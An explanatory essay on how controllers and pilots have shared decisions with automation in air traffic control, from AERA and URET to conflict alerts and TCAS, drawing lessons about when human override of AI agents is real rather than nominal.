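# What air traffic control's history with decision-support tools teaches about humans overriding AI agents

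## How controllers, pilots and machines share decisions in air traffic control

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding while keeping them moving. Controllers on the ground follow traffic on radar displays and give instructions by radio, and pilots fly those instructions. Since the 1970s, both groups have worked with a growing collection of software that predicts where aircraft will be some minutes ahead, sounds an alarm when two aircraft get too close and, in the cockpit, picks an escape manoeuvre. Officially, people kept the final say over nearly all of it.

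That history now matters outside aviation because of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps without approval for each one. Someone supervising an agent has roughly the job that controllers and pilots have had with their tools, which is to watch a fast machine that is usually right and stop it when it is wrong. How well people can do this depends heavily on who is responsible for what, and aviation has settled that in unusual detail.

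### Sectors, separation and clearances

Aviation authorities divide the sky into three-dimensional blocks called sectors and put one controller or a small team in charge of each. The controller's first duty is to keep aircraft separated by at least a minimum distance, either sideways or vertically. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the sideways minimum at 3 nautical miles close to a radar antenna and usually 5 nautical miles on the long en route stretches between airports. The usual vertical minimum is 1,000 feet, according to the magazine Flying. Two aircraft are in conflict when they are on course to be closer than both the sideways and vertical minimums at the same time.

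Aircraft can lose separation without nearly colliding. Two airliners 5 miles apart would take half an hour to meet if they were flying the same way with the rear one 10 knots faster, but less than 19 seconds if they were flying head-on at 480 knots each.

A flight crosses many sectors, and strict rules govern each handover. Under the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*, a controller must eliminate any potential conflict with other traffic in their care before transferring an aircraft, and must coordinate with neighbouring controllers before giving an instruction that affects those controllers' airspace. The long-range air traffic plan of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, similarly requires that it be clear who is responsible for separating aircraft before anyone starts doing so. The responsible party may delegate the job only temporarily, and both sides must know what condition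 ends the delegation.

Controllers exercise their authority through clearances, which give pilots permission to proceed under stated conditions. Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, quoting the FAA's manual for pilots, says the purpose of a clearance is to prevent collisions between "known" aircraft. A controller cannot protect a pilot from traffic that the controller doesn't know about. The pilot reads back the important parts of the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes, so either can catch an error before the aircraft moves. According to the FAA's *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities*, pilots should question any heading or altitude they believe is wrong. The duties of pilot and controller overlap on purpose, so that each can make up for the other's failures.

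Pilots can also refuse, using the standard word "unable". The FAA (2022) gave the example of a disoriented pilot who could have said "unable" but instead accepted a take-off clearance, started rolling down the runway in the wrong direction and ended up on the grass. Controllers use the same word to turn down pilots' requests.

Pilots have less freedom to refuse a clearance once they have accepted it. Under the federal rule, the eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a pilot may depart from a clearance only after getting an amended one, in an emergency, or in response to an instruction from the aircraft's collision avoidance system. In the last two cases, the pilot must tell the controller as soon as possible.

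### Limiting the traffic

None of this works if a controller has more aircraft than one person can think about. Traffic managers therefore try to limit traffic before it reaches the sector. Each American sector has an alert threshold, the Monitor Alert Parameter, based on a model of controller workload. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) describes how the FAA's software raised an alert for any 15-minute interval in which predicted demand exceeded this threshold.

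The FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* recommends looking 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead. Managers can change the alert threshold when storms or equipment failures make a sector harder to work. The threshold isn't a hard cap, so an alert requires them to analyse the problem but not to close the sector. For a red alert, they warn the controllers' area, recommend a response, and log what they did, even if they decided to do nothing.

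If there really is too much traffic, managers can thin it out in several ways. They can require a fixed number of miles between successive aircraft on a route. NBAA, the American business aviation association, explains that in a ground delay programme, managers hold flights at their departure airports so that arrivals match what the destination can handle. An airspace flow programme does the same for crowded airspace. The most restrictive measure is the ground stop, which overrides every other flow measure under the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*. No aircraft may be released from a ground stop without the approval of whoever imposed it.

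Limits on traffic flow matter a lot for oversight because controllers need spare attention to judge whether a computer's advice makes sense. Overloaded controllers mostly can't do this, even if the manual gives them final authority.

### Who decides as time runs out

ICAO's plan has three layers of protection: planning, separation by a controller or pilot, and collision avoidance. Treating the control-room alarm separately helps because the alarm changes how much time the controller has. The times below are rough and depend on how fast the aircraft are closing.

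| Layer | Time left before a collision | Who decides | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and flow limits | Hours | Traffic managers, working with controllers and airlines | A pilot may decline to depart, but may not leave early |
| Tactical control | Minutes | The sector controller | The pilot, by answering "unable" or declaring an emergency |
| Conflict alert | About a minute or two | The controller, prompted by software | The controller may dismiss the alert; the pilot may still refuse the resulting instruction |
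| TCAS | Under a minute | Software selects the manoeuvre and the pilots fly it | The pilots, who then take on the responsibility; the controller may not contradict the manoeuvre |

Conflict alert software, which Europeans call short-term conflict alert (STCA), projects radar tracks a short way forward and warns the controller that two aircraft are about to lose separation. It does not direct the aircraft, so the controller still has to check the situation, decide what to do and speak to the pilots. The FAA requires controllers to warn pilots of unsafe proximity, and explicitly leaves it to them to judge what is unsafe.

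The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a cockpit system that uses signals from nearby aircraft. It first gives a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, a vertical manoeuvre for the pilots to fly, such as a climb or descent.

The usual order of authority reverses once a pilot reports following a resolution advisory. FAA rules then forbid the controller to issue any instruction that contradicts the advisory, and the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others. The controller resumes that responsibility when the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude, or when the manoeuvre is over and the controller can see that separation exists again. Until then, the controller keeps passing on traffic information and must not assume that other nearby aircraft are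 taking part in the manoeuvre.

Pilots can physically ignore the advisory. But according to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, an immediate and correct response is essential, and a crew that doesn't respond effectively takes the responsibility on itself.

Another rule about this last layer seems wise well beyond aviation. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) argued that collision avoidance must not depend on the equipment used for separation, since it has to work when that equipment has failed. It also ruled out counting collision avoidance when calculating whether separation is safe enough, so planners can't use TCAS to justify spacing aircraft more closely.

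### Four outcomes, and why the override rate misleads

An override is a person's decision to reject, stop or reverse what a machine advises or does. The machine may be right or wrong, and the person may accept or override it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The machine is right | The machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts | Right acceptance: a pilot follows a sound order to climb | Wrong acceptance: a controller sends a suggested clearance that creates a new conflict |
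| The person overrides | Wrong override: a pilot ignores a sound order to climb | Right override: a controller rejects a suggested route through a storm missing from the software's data |

It is tempting to measure oversight by counting overrides. The count alone says almost nothing. Suppose a share *w* of the machine's advice is wrong, and the person overrides a share *h* of the wrong advice and a share *f* of the right advice. The override rate is then

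*wh* + (1 − *w*)*f*

and very different people can produce the same figure. Take two control rooms that each receive 100 pieces of advice, ten of them wrong. Controllers in the first room reject exactly those ten. In the second room they reject ten good pieces and accept all ten bad ones. Both rooms have an override rate of 10%, but the first has made no mistakes and the second has made twenty.

A high override rate might mean that controllers are alert and the tool is poor, or that the tool is good and controllers are stubborn. A low rate might mean that the tool is excellent, or that people click "accept" without reading. To tell these apart, someone has to check a sample of both accepted and rejected advice, and accepted advice is easy to leave unexamined when nothing went wrong.

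Even with a careful check, it is hard to tell whether a controller responded correctly to an alert. If the controller turns the aircraft, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. A controller who considered an alert and dismissed it may also leave the same record as one who never noticed it, though only the first overrode it. Mistaken overrides also vary in severity, since rejecting a good shortcut burns some fuel, while rejecting a good resolution advisory can kill everyone on two aircraft.

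### Stages and levels of automation

What there is to override depends on which part of the job the machine does. The standard vocabulary comes from Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They split a task into four stages and asked, for each, how much of it the machine does. Air traffic control has tools at every stage:

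- Gathering information: radar processing software merges the signals from several sensors into one symbol for each aircraft.
- Analysing it: conflict alert projects the tracks forward and flags dangerous pairs.
- Deciding: TCAS selects a climb or a descent. (It also gathers and analyses its own data, as most tools that decide things must.)
- Acting: data link, a digital message channel to the cockpit, transmits a clearance after a single input from the controller.

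The best-known scale for levels of automation has ten steps. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study of automation for the FAA's controllers, applied it to how decisions and actions are chosen. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if the computer decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

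The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than its size on the scale suggests. If the supervisor is distracted, the system no longer waits for approval but goes ahead as if the supervisor had given it.

The National Research Council said the level of automation should depend on a decision's uncertainty and risk. Handing an aircraft's electronic record to the next controller has predictable consequences, so a computer can decide it. The council wanted lower levels of automation for decisions such as clearances, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the clearance incorrectly.

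The scale is more useful for describing machines than for describing how much freedom people have. A TCAS resolution advisory counts as level 4 because it gives pilots one suggestion, which they carry out themselves. Yet pilots have far less practical freedom to refuse it than a controller has to refuse a more efficient route proposed by a level 5 tool. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agreed with fellow researcher David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that how people interact with automation probably depends on more than how they process information.

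### When authority is more than nominal

An organisation's procedures can give humans the final say even if nobody it employs is able to use it. The arrangements above suggest four tests of whether a person has real authority over a machine: time, information, competence and the power to act. Badly failing any one of them is probably enough to make the authority nominal, since plenty of time doesn't help someone who can't see what is wrong.

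The time available to override a system runs from the moment a person could first notice a problem to the last moment at which refusing would change the result. In that time the person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act, along with whatever else they are doing. A traffic manager with two hours easily has enough time. A pilot who receives a resolution advisory barely has time to fly the manoeuvre, let alone check it. That is a good reason to decide beforehand who must follow which instructions.

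The information test is whether the person can tell good advice from bad using something other than the advice itself. In the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A.3. Automation roadmap*, a European plan for future control rooms, a supervising controller can override automation because of operational knowledge that the automation lacks. That is sensible, but it only works if the controller still has such knowledge. If a display shows the machine's conclusion without the traffic behind it or any sign of how certain it is, the supervisor has to guess whether the conclusion is right.

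Competence means being able to judge the machine's work and take it over. The National Research Council found that controllers are good at solving problems creatively and negotiating with one another when they have accurate information. But they are weak at projecting complicated flight paths forward in time and at watching for rare, unexpected events, which is largely what supervising a reliable machine involves.

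Finally, a refusal has to take effect, and the person refusing has to be able to bear the consequences. "Unable" meets both conditions well because it is one short word that everyone knows, and using it is a normal part of the job. Formal permission alone is weaker. The guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation lists fear of later FAA scrutiny among the reasons a crew might hesitate to leave its clearance and follow TCAS, even though the law allows the deviation. A controller who rejects the machine's plan also needs another one ready to transmit, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while people talk it over.

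## From automated control to advisory tools, 1970s to 2000s

In March 1981 the FAA published a design for AERA (Automated En Route Air Traffic Control), a system in which controllers would normally no longer control individual aircraft. A computer would plan each flight's path, find the conflicts, pick the solutions and send the clearances. No control room ever used AERA, but by 2006 every en route centre in the United States had a tool descended from it that left every clearance to controllers.

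### What the computer was to decide

The planners' main argument was fuel savings. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis (1981), in *The AERA Concept*, calculated that using 3% less fuel could raise airline profits by as much as 30%, and they used flights from New York's La Guardia airport to Washington to illustrate the waste. Until shortly before, controllers had kept these aircraft at 16,000 to 17,000 feet instead of the 24,000 to 26,000 feet that would have suited them, and the aircraft burned 7 to 8% more fuel as a result. The rule kept them away from other traffic higher up, but according to traffic records such encounters came up only about 1% of the time, or 3% in peak periods, so nearly every flight burned the extra fuel unnecessarily. There was enough airspace, but controllers couldn't coordinate each flight separately with the neighbouring sectors, so they applied one rule to all of them.

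AERA's computer would have checked each flight individually, projecting its flight plan 10 to 30 minutes ahead and looking for aircraft that would come too close. It would have chosen the changes that disturbed the requested routes least. Unless a controller intervened, it would then have sent the clearances by data link or synthetic voice and registered the pilots' acknowledgements. This looks like level 6 on the ten-step scale of automation, where a person has a limited time to veto. But controllers would have had no duty to monitor the clearances, so the veto would have given them little more control than being told afterwards.

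Controllers would still have handled the awkward cases, such as emergencies, aerial refuelling, parachute drops and pilots who didn't like their clearance. They could take over an aircraft from the computer by entering its call sign, but would then have to separate it from all other traffic themselves. The planners expected that controllers would more often tell the computer to solve a conflict with a turn instead of a change of altitude, and let it work out the heading and send it.

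Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis acknowledged the objection that people may be bad at monitoring a process they aren't closely involved in. They replied, weakly, that this shouldn't be a major problem because controllers would still review traffic flows and resolve the occasional conflict. Their better safeguard was to avoid the need for quick intervention. AERA's clearances were meant to leave at least ten minutes of conflict-free flight, and neighbouring facilities would hold backup clearances in case a centre failed. If a conflict still arose, a separate monitoring function would alert the controller and issue its own avoidance instructions unless the controller stopped it, so the design hardly depended on human judgement in the most urgent cases.

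### Why the plan shrank

The FAA's existing computers couldn't run all this, so the 1981 report also proposed stopgaps. One would plan conflict-free paths but leave the controller to issue each clearance. Another FAA document divided AERA into six packages of functions that the agency would develop one at a time.

By 1985 the FAA expected to have AERA's first phase running in 1993 and the third, which would eliminate human sector controllers, by 2000. These dates come from *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, Nelson's (2024) memoir of working on the programme at MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that did much of the FAA's engineering. Every phase depended on new computers, which the FAA was buying through a larger project called the Advanced Automation System. Westrum, in *Is There A Role For A "Test Controller"*, described that project as in trouble, with a price of over $4 billion, about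 1.6 million lines of code to write and specifications that the FAA kept revising. Congress cancelled it in 1994, which left AERA without the computers it needed.

Nelson had helped to calculate the plan's costs and benefits. His team found that the savings to airlines and other airspace users would comfortably exceed the costs, even after allowing for overruns. The FAA had also promised that the plan would reduce its own spending, but the team found that it would not. The new workstations had more screens and processors to maintain. Merging small facilities into big ones would raise pay, because controllers' salaries depended on how much traffic their facility handled. *Back To The Future*, a retelling by the international controllers' federation IFATCA, adds that the planners had counted on needing far fewer controllers and forgot that they would want staffed facilities as a backup.

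Nelson was an insider who regrets the cancellation, and he admits that his former colleagues disagree about what went wrong. Writing from Europe, Benoit, Garcia-Avello and colleagues (1994), in *On-line Handling of Air Traffic*, said that the American programme had never looked fully realistic, partly because its developers and its future users didn't understand each other well. The sources also disagree about when the programme ended. Ehrmanntraut (2010), in *Full Automation of Air Traffic Management in High Complexity Airspace*, says the third phase was abandoned in 1989, but Nelson was working on it from 1990 to 1993, so 1989 is probably too early.

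Klein's *The Human Air Traffic Management Role* reports MITRE's late work on the AERA programme, which turned the controller into a "traffic manager" who would oversee a highly automated system. Nelson argued for something similar but concedes that he never had a simulation good enough to demonstrate it. Nobody found out whether people could do the job, which is the most interesting question about AERA.

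### How URET works

The part of AERA that survived was the part that compared flight plans and looked for conflicts. MITRE developed it into URET, the User Request Evaluation Tool. Celio, Walker and McFarland (2000), in *User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Benefits During Free Flight Phase 1*, explain how it works:

1. URET takes flight plans and radar tracks from the centre's main computer. It adds forecast winds and temperatures, local airspace data and the performance of each type of aircraft, and computes a trajectory, which is the aircraft's expected position and altitude at each moment ahead.
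2. It keeps comparing the radar track with the trajectory. If an aircraft is climbing more slowly than expected, for example, URET adjusts the predicted path to match.
3. It checks the trajectories against each other and against restricted airspace, up to 20 minutes ahead. When it finds a conflict, it works out which sector should deal with it and alerts that sector.
4. The controller can enter a different route, altitude or speed as a "trial plan". URET checks the trial plan for conflicts before any pilot hears about it.
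5. If the controller likes the result, a further entry sends it to the main computer as a change to the flight plan. The controller still has to give the pilot the clearance.

The alerts go to the data controller, who assists the radar controller at the same sector, according to Aviation Today (2002). This makes sense because the radar controller is busy talking to aircraft and has less attention for a problem 20 minutes away.

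Small speed errors add up over 20 minutes, though. An aircraft flying 10 knots faster than URET assumed will be a third of a nautical mile ahead of its predicted position after two minutes, but more than 3 miles ahead after 20, which is most of the usual 5-mile minimum separation. Some predicted conflicts will therefore disappear without any action, so it helps to have someone who can wait and look again.

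### What the trials found

URET's field trials began at the Indianapolis centre in January 1996 and at Memphis in June 1997. At first it checked for conflicts only when a controller asked, but it soon did so continuously. By 2000, about 800 people at the two centres had trained on it, and it was running 22 hours a day.

Celio and colleagues also reviewed past operational errors, in which a controller's mistake let aircraft get closer than the minimum separation. In the 21 cases with reliable data, URET gave an average of 7 minutes' warning. That is plenty of time to turn an aircraft, but only if the controller is scanning the alerts. Their claim that such errors "should not occur" with URET assumes that controllers would always be doing so.

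Controllers could file a report when they thought URET had made a mistake. Just over 80 reports, about 10% of the total, described missed alerts. In most of these, URET had found the conflict but had alerted a different sector from the one the controller expected, or had displayed it late. Less than 1% of reports, fewer than about ten, described false alerts, and MITRE concluded that these weren't a primary concern for controllers. But controllers who ignored a useless alert may not have bothered to report it. GAO's *Air Traffic Control*, a review by Congress's audit office, analysed the assessments by the FAA and MITRE but did not independently verify the performance data.

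The rollout of URET was quick by the FAA's standards. Lockheed Martin won a $204 million contract for the production version in September 1999, and MITRE reports that six centres started using it between December 2001 and April 2002. AIN's *URET Comes Online at En Route Centers* (2006) reported that it was operating at all 20 centres.

The savings came from lifting the kind of restriction that AERA's planners had complained about. Aviation Today's *PARR Resolving Problems Strategically* (2003) put them at roughly $18 million a year at Indianapolis and Memphis, from more direct routes and fewer altitude limits. In one simulation, removing nearly all such restrictions saved $620 million a year nationally. MITRE thought 30 to 50% of the maximum was achievable, but only with software that could also propose solutions to conflicts. MITRE built an add-on that ranked possible solutions for the controller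 to choose from, but Ehrmanntraut still listed it as a prototype in 2010.

### Arrival tools, ERATO and ARC2000

Software for sequencing arrivals had a narrower job than AERA, since the aircraft are all heading for the same few runways. Benoit and colleagues saw computer-generated advice on arrivals as the right first step towards more automation. NASA's arrival-sequencing tools made up the Center-TRACON Automation System, or CTAS. (A TRACON is a radar facility that handles traffic around large airports.) One of them, the Traffic Management Advisor, predicts when aircraft will arrive, puts them in order and gives each a time to enter the approach area. Controllers decide how to absorb the delay, for instance by slowing or turning an aircraft. Another, the passive Final Approach Spacing Tool, suggested a runway and a place in the landing order. It was "passive" because it didn't propose headings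 or speeds.

The FAA put both tools into the same deployment programme as URET. At Denver and Dallas/Fort Worth, groups of working controllers tested new software and then trained their colleagues to use it, and Westrum thought this had gone very well. But controllers can easily do without a tool that assigns target times, and one near Washington had been switched off before the midair collision of 2025. Jean-Marc Garot used to run the Experimental Centre of Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic management organisation. In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (2022), he doesn't believe in sequencing by time at all, because small early differences can make the whole prediction wrong.

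The French approach started from how controllers think. Gaillard and Leroux, in *Improving Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers assume each aircraft will behave as usual and watch one or two values that would show if it didn't. In very heavy traffic, they may stop checking those values. Assessing a single conflict, normally a quick job, could then take 7 or 8 minutes because they kept switching between problems.

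Their tool, ERATO (En-Route Air Traffic Organizer), was meant to reduce the number of aircraft a controller had to consider at once. For a given aircraft, it used about 3,000 rules drawn from controllers' expertise to pick out the others that might conflict with it or get in the way of a solution. Even with more than 25 aircraft in the sector, the group never exceeded 12, and the researchers thought a controller could handle about 15 efficiently. A filter like this can hide an aircraft that matters, particularly if the controller does something the rules don't cover. ERATO therefore compared what the aircraft were doing with what its rules predicted, and warned the controller when the filtered group had to change.

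Gaillard and Leroux left automatic conflict detection and resolution out of ERATO because they wanted controllers to stay in practice for as long as they might have to make decisions, even occasionally. They presented the idea to more than 180 qualified controllers, and a later study, *Advanced decision aids for Air Traffic Controllers*, found people using ERATO in ways its designers hadn't expected. The French Ministry of Ecology's *ERATO* (2022) dates its use by 700 controllers in France and Italy from the end of 2015, a quarter of a century after the research began. By then ERATO included medium-term conflict detection, a partial departure from the original design.

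ARC2000 was Europe's attempt at full automation. Brüggen, in *Will we ever automate the tasks of the ATCO?*, remembers it as sending clearances to aircraft without a controller. Eurocontrol's Experimental Centre worked on it in the early 1990s, assuming that aircraft would follow very precise paths in both space and time. According to Ehrmanntraut, it got no further than a demonstrator in fast-time simulation and ended in 1995 with few results. Fast-time simulation has no human controllers in it, so controllers never had the chance to refuse the system. PHARE, a larger European programme that ran until 1999, also relied on precise trajectories, but it gave controllers interactive displays for solving conflicts themselves instead of automatic solutions.

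### Should a person approve every decision?

The best-known argument for keeping people in charge came from Charles Billings, a NASA scientist who studied cockpit automation. He argued that pilots and controllers must be in command because they are responsible for safety. To be in command, they have to be involved and informed, so they need automation they can monitor and predict. This approach became known as human-centred automation.

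In its first report, *Flight to the Future* (1997), the National Research Council's panel considered revolutionary changes in controllers' aids a realistic prospect. But in 1998 the council rejected the idea that control rooms should use a technology just because it exists. It said designers should automate what people do badly and support what they do well. They should also involve controllers in development, test the tools with people in simulations, introduce them gradually and watch closely what happens.

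I find the panel's point about failures the most convincing.

 

The Advanced Automation System's designers had worked to numerical reliability targets, but the panel distrusted such numbers because analysts can't foresee every way a system might fail. Hardly anyone would have predicted, for example, that a construction worker with a backhoe would cut the power to New York's approach control facility. Controllers have to take over after a failure like that, and the National Research Council noted the concern that heavy automation could leave them too little involved in the work to do so.

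The opposing case is that human approval limits how much traffic the system can handle. Suppose each flight takes *s* seconds of a controller's attention, and the controller can safely be busy for a share *u* of the time. The sector can then handle at most

3,600 × *u* / *s*

flights an hour. If *s* is 60 seconds and *u* is 0.7 (both invented for illustration), the limit is 42. Splitting the sector helps less than it seems to, because extra handovers make *s* bigger. An advisory tool raises the limit only if it saves more time than it takes to use.

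Ehrmanntraut thinks tools for solving conflicts often failed this test. Most of the work lies in carrying out a solution, and without data link the controller still had to talk to the pilots. Controllers found that the tools added to their workload. The tools also tended to derive solutions from geometry, often ones that controllers wouldn't have chosen.

If a computer handles routine flights by itself, this limit mostly goes away. But traffic can then grow beyond what people could manage without the computer, so they can't serve as a backup unless the system can reduce traffic quickly. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis acknowledged that planning for failures would restrict how far AERA could relax the old rules.

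Ehrmanntraut compared doing nothing with low, medium and high automation. Full automation rated best on safety, capacity and growth, and worst on investment cost, transition time, feasibility and jobs. It would also need an expensive fallback system. The comparison was qualitative, so the best option depends on how the criteria are weighted. Even he expected full automation, if it ever came, to develop gradually from human-centred tools.

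### Why the advisory tools survived

Advisory tools may have succeeded because they gave advice early and left controllers free to choose. Garot says of controllers that "they use tools only if they help them". URET fits this explanation, since its alerts usually left time to think and controllers could use it to test their own ideas.

But this doesn't explain why automated control never arrived. Congress cancelled the Advanced Automation System when its costs rose, which affected AERA's modest early phases as well as its ambitious last one. URET had a $204 million contract and worked alongside the existing main computer. A cheap add-on had a much better chance of being deployed than a multibillion-dollar replacement, whether controllers or software made the decisions.

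*Failures in the automation of air traffic control* goes further and argues that nobody has ever seriously tried to automate air traffic control. That seems unfair to the roughly 150 people Nelson remembers working on AERA around 1990, but it is accurate about operations, since neither AERA's final phase nor ARC2000 ever separated real aircraft. Their cancellation is therefore poor evidence that automated control would have failed or that controllers would have rejected it.

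Labour relations are a weaker explanation. The AERA report came out a little over four months before the American controllers' strike of August 1981, so it can't have been a response to the strike. Nelson recalls that the threat to jobs was a sensitive subject, but he believes his team had some success persuading controllers that supervising would be better than high-pressure tactical work. He doesn't blame the controllers for the cancellation.

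Controllers' involvement in the design may have mattered more. Westrum reports Patrick Dujardin's suggestion that involving controllers early discourages important advances, because they are comfortable only with equipment that seems familiar. If so, advisory tools were popular partly because they changed so little. Westrum also found that having controllers represented on a design team didn't guarantee much current expertise. One team ended up with eleven supervisors and one controller, and supervisors tended to lose their controlling skills.

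VERA, a tool in use at Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre since 1993, comes closest to a direct test of the explanation. A controller selects two aircraft, and VERA shows how close they will pass. An early version also suggested how to resolve the conflict. Maastricht kept the distance display but disabled the suggestions, because the predictions were too inaccurate and the advice kept changing. Controllers had been free to ignore the suggestions, but these were of little use if they changed before controllers could act on them.

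## Conflict alerts and false alarms in the control room

Maastricht's controllers could do without VERA's suggestions because solving conflicts was already their job. A conflict alert is harder to do without because it is meant to catch conflicts that controllers have missed. The alert doesn't propose a solution, so a controller can override it only by deciding that the warning needs no response. In busy American sectors, controllers do this many times a shift and are nearly always right.

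### How the software decides to raise an alert

The FAA's systems use many complicated algorithms, but Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, reduce them to the same few steps:

1. Choose a distance between aircraft that counts as safe.
2. Choose a look-ahead time at least as long as controllers and pilots need to deal with most dangerous situations.
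3. Project each aircraft's track forward from now to the end of the look-ahead time.
4. Calculate how far apart the aircraft will be at each projected moment.
5. Raise an alert if any of those distances is no greater than the safe one.

The hard choice is the look-ahead time, which has to cover the controller's reaction, the radio exchange and the manoeuvre. Allendoerfer and colleagues put the minimum at 20 seconds and thought the true figure was probably higher. A radio exchange about a manoeuvre takes about 11 seconds, and an aircraft set up for landing needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing.

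Conflict alert settings vary a lot. Systems at American approach facilities look 40 seconds ahead, according to the FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs*. Ireland's system gives 90 seconds' warning, and IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025) describes a European one that alerts controllers two minutes before the predicted loss of separation.

A longer look-ahead catches more conflicts while there is still time to act but, as with URET, errors in the projection grow. If an aircraft's true heading differs from the projected one by an angle *θ*, then after a time *t* at speed *v* it will be off the projected path by about

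*v* × *t* × sin *θ*

At 480 knots, an error of 5 degrees puts the aircraft half a mile off after 40 seconds and 1.4 miles off after two minutes.

Missing information about the pilots' plans causes worse mistakes. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other and would lose separation in 45 seconds, but one is due to turn away in 12. Software that looks 40 seconds ahead and has no data about the turn will raise an alert in five seconds. With a look-ahead of 30 seconds it won't raise one, because the aircraft will turn while the predicted loss is still 33 seconds away. But if the pilot forgets to turn, the shorter setting will alert the controller ten seconds later than the longer one would.

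Allendoerfer and colleagues call the unnecessary alert in this example a "false alert but early". Its opposite is a "hit but late", a correct alert that comes too late to prevent the loss of separation. Changing the look-ahead reduces one but increases the other. Some late alerts are unavoidable, for example when an aircraft landing on one of two close parallel runways suddenly swerves towards the other.

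The Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW) works in a similar way but compares one aircraft with the ground. The software divides the area into a grid with a safe altitude for each cell, and it warns the controller if an aircraft is below that altitude or soon will be. Large cells cause unnecessary warnings, because one hill or radio mast can set the limit for a whole cell. Wrong altitudes in the grid can cause them on every approach. Allendoerfer and colleagues transcribed a conversation in which a pilot asked why flying an approach exactly as published kept triggering low-altitude alerts. The controller blamed wrong altitudes in the grid, said that controllers still had to pass on the warning, and didn't know whether anyone would ever fix the problem.

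The alerts also look and sound different depending on the type of facility. At American en route centres, the label beside the aircraft's symbol flashes silently, according to *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021). Approach facilities add a rapid high tone for a conflict and a warble for low altitude.

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alerts

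Designers tolerate false alerts because a missed conflict can kill people, while an unnecessary look at the screen takes only a few seconds. Even a good detector will produce more false alerts than true ones if real conflicts are rare.

Take 10,000 encounters between aircraft, of which 1% are true conflicts. The software detects 95% of the true conflicts and wrongly raises an alert for 5% of the harmless encounters. It therefore gives 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, and the chance that any given alert is true is

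(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

A controller who assumed that every alert was false would be right 84% of the time. Detecting every conflict would raise the share of true alerts to only 17%. To make half of the alerts true, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%.

Good controllers make the figures look worse. If they resolve nine out of ten conflicts before the software would detect them, true conflicts fall to about 0.1% of encounters and only about 2% of alerts are true. The software hasn't changed, but it now seems almost useless to the people it is meant to help. (People who approve the actions of AI agents one at a time face the same arithmetic when nearly all the requests are harmless.)

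### What controllers did with 785 alerts

The FAA asked for Allendoerfer's study after a midair collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. In both cases, controllers seemed to have missed the alert or failed to respond to it properly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, had reached similar conclusions in 11 investigations between 2002 and 2006.

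Twenty-two facilities supplied computer records, most covering a week, that contained 36,705 conflict alerts and 11,744 low-altitude warnings. At Atlanta's en route centre, controllers received 4,911 conflict alerts in 14 busy hours, or nearly six a minute across the centre.

The researchers couldn't listen to the radio recordings for all of these, so they mostly picked the sectors and hours with the most alerts. They transcribed what controllers said to or about the aircraft from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after it. This gave them 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings, excluding two of the 22 facilities whose recordings were missing or unusable.

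| | Conflict alerts, en route | Conflict alerts, near airports | Low-altitude warnings, en route | Low-altitude warnings, near airports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts examined | 231 | 376 | 46 | 132 |
| No response from the controller | 62% | 44% | 91% | 61% |
| Nuisance or unnecessary, at most | 87% | 81% | 97% | 87% |

None of these alerts ended in an operational error.

The estimates in the last row count both alerts that got no response and alerts that came after the controller had already responded. Of the aircraft that received a response to a conflict, 67% received it before the alert (68% for low-altitude warnings). En route, 38% of conflict alerts got a response. Two-thirds of that is about 25%, which added to the 62% with no response gives the 87% in the table. The same calculation gives the other three estimates.

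These are upper limits, as Allendoerfer and colleagues indicate with "as many as". The sum counts an alert as unnecessary if the controller had already said anything relevant, even if the alert then prompted a further instruction. A year later, the same team's *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gave lower figures of 62% for en route conflict alerts and 44% for those near airports. These are the shares of alerts that got no response.

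Many of the unanswered alerts probably involved aircraft flying close together on purpose. Military aircraft in their own airspace, training flights and similar special cases made up 52% of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts and 85% of those in en route low-altitude warnings. Other alerts ended before any response could have taken effect. About 31% of en route conflict alerts lasted no more than one 12-second radar update.

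When controllers did respond to a conflict, they gave a traffic advisory or a safety alert to more than 90% of the aircraft but told only about a third to change course, speed or altitude. In the 23 cases where the first response was an ordinary instruction given after the alert, the median delay was 88 seconds, more than twice the look-ahead now used in American approach facilities. These controllers evidently judged for themselves when a situation became urgent.

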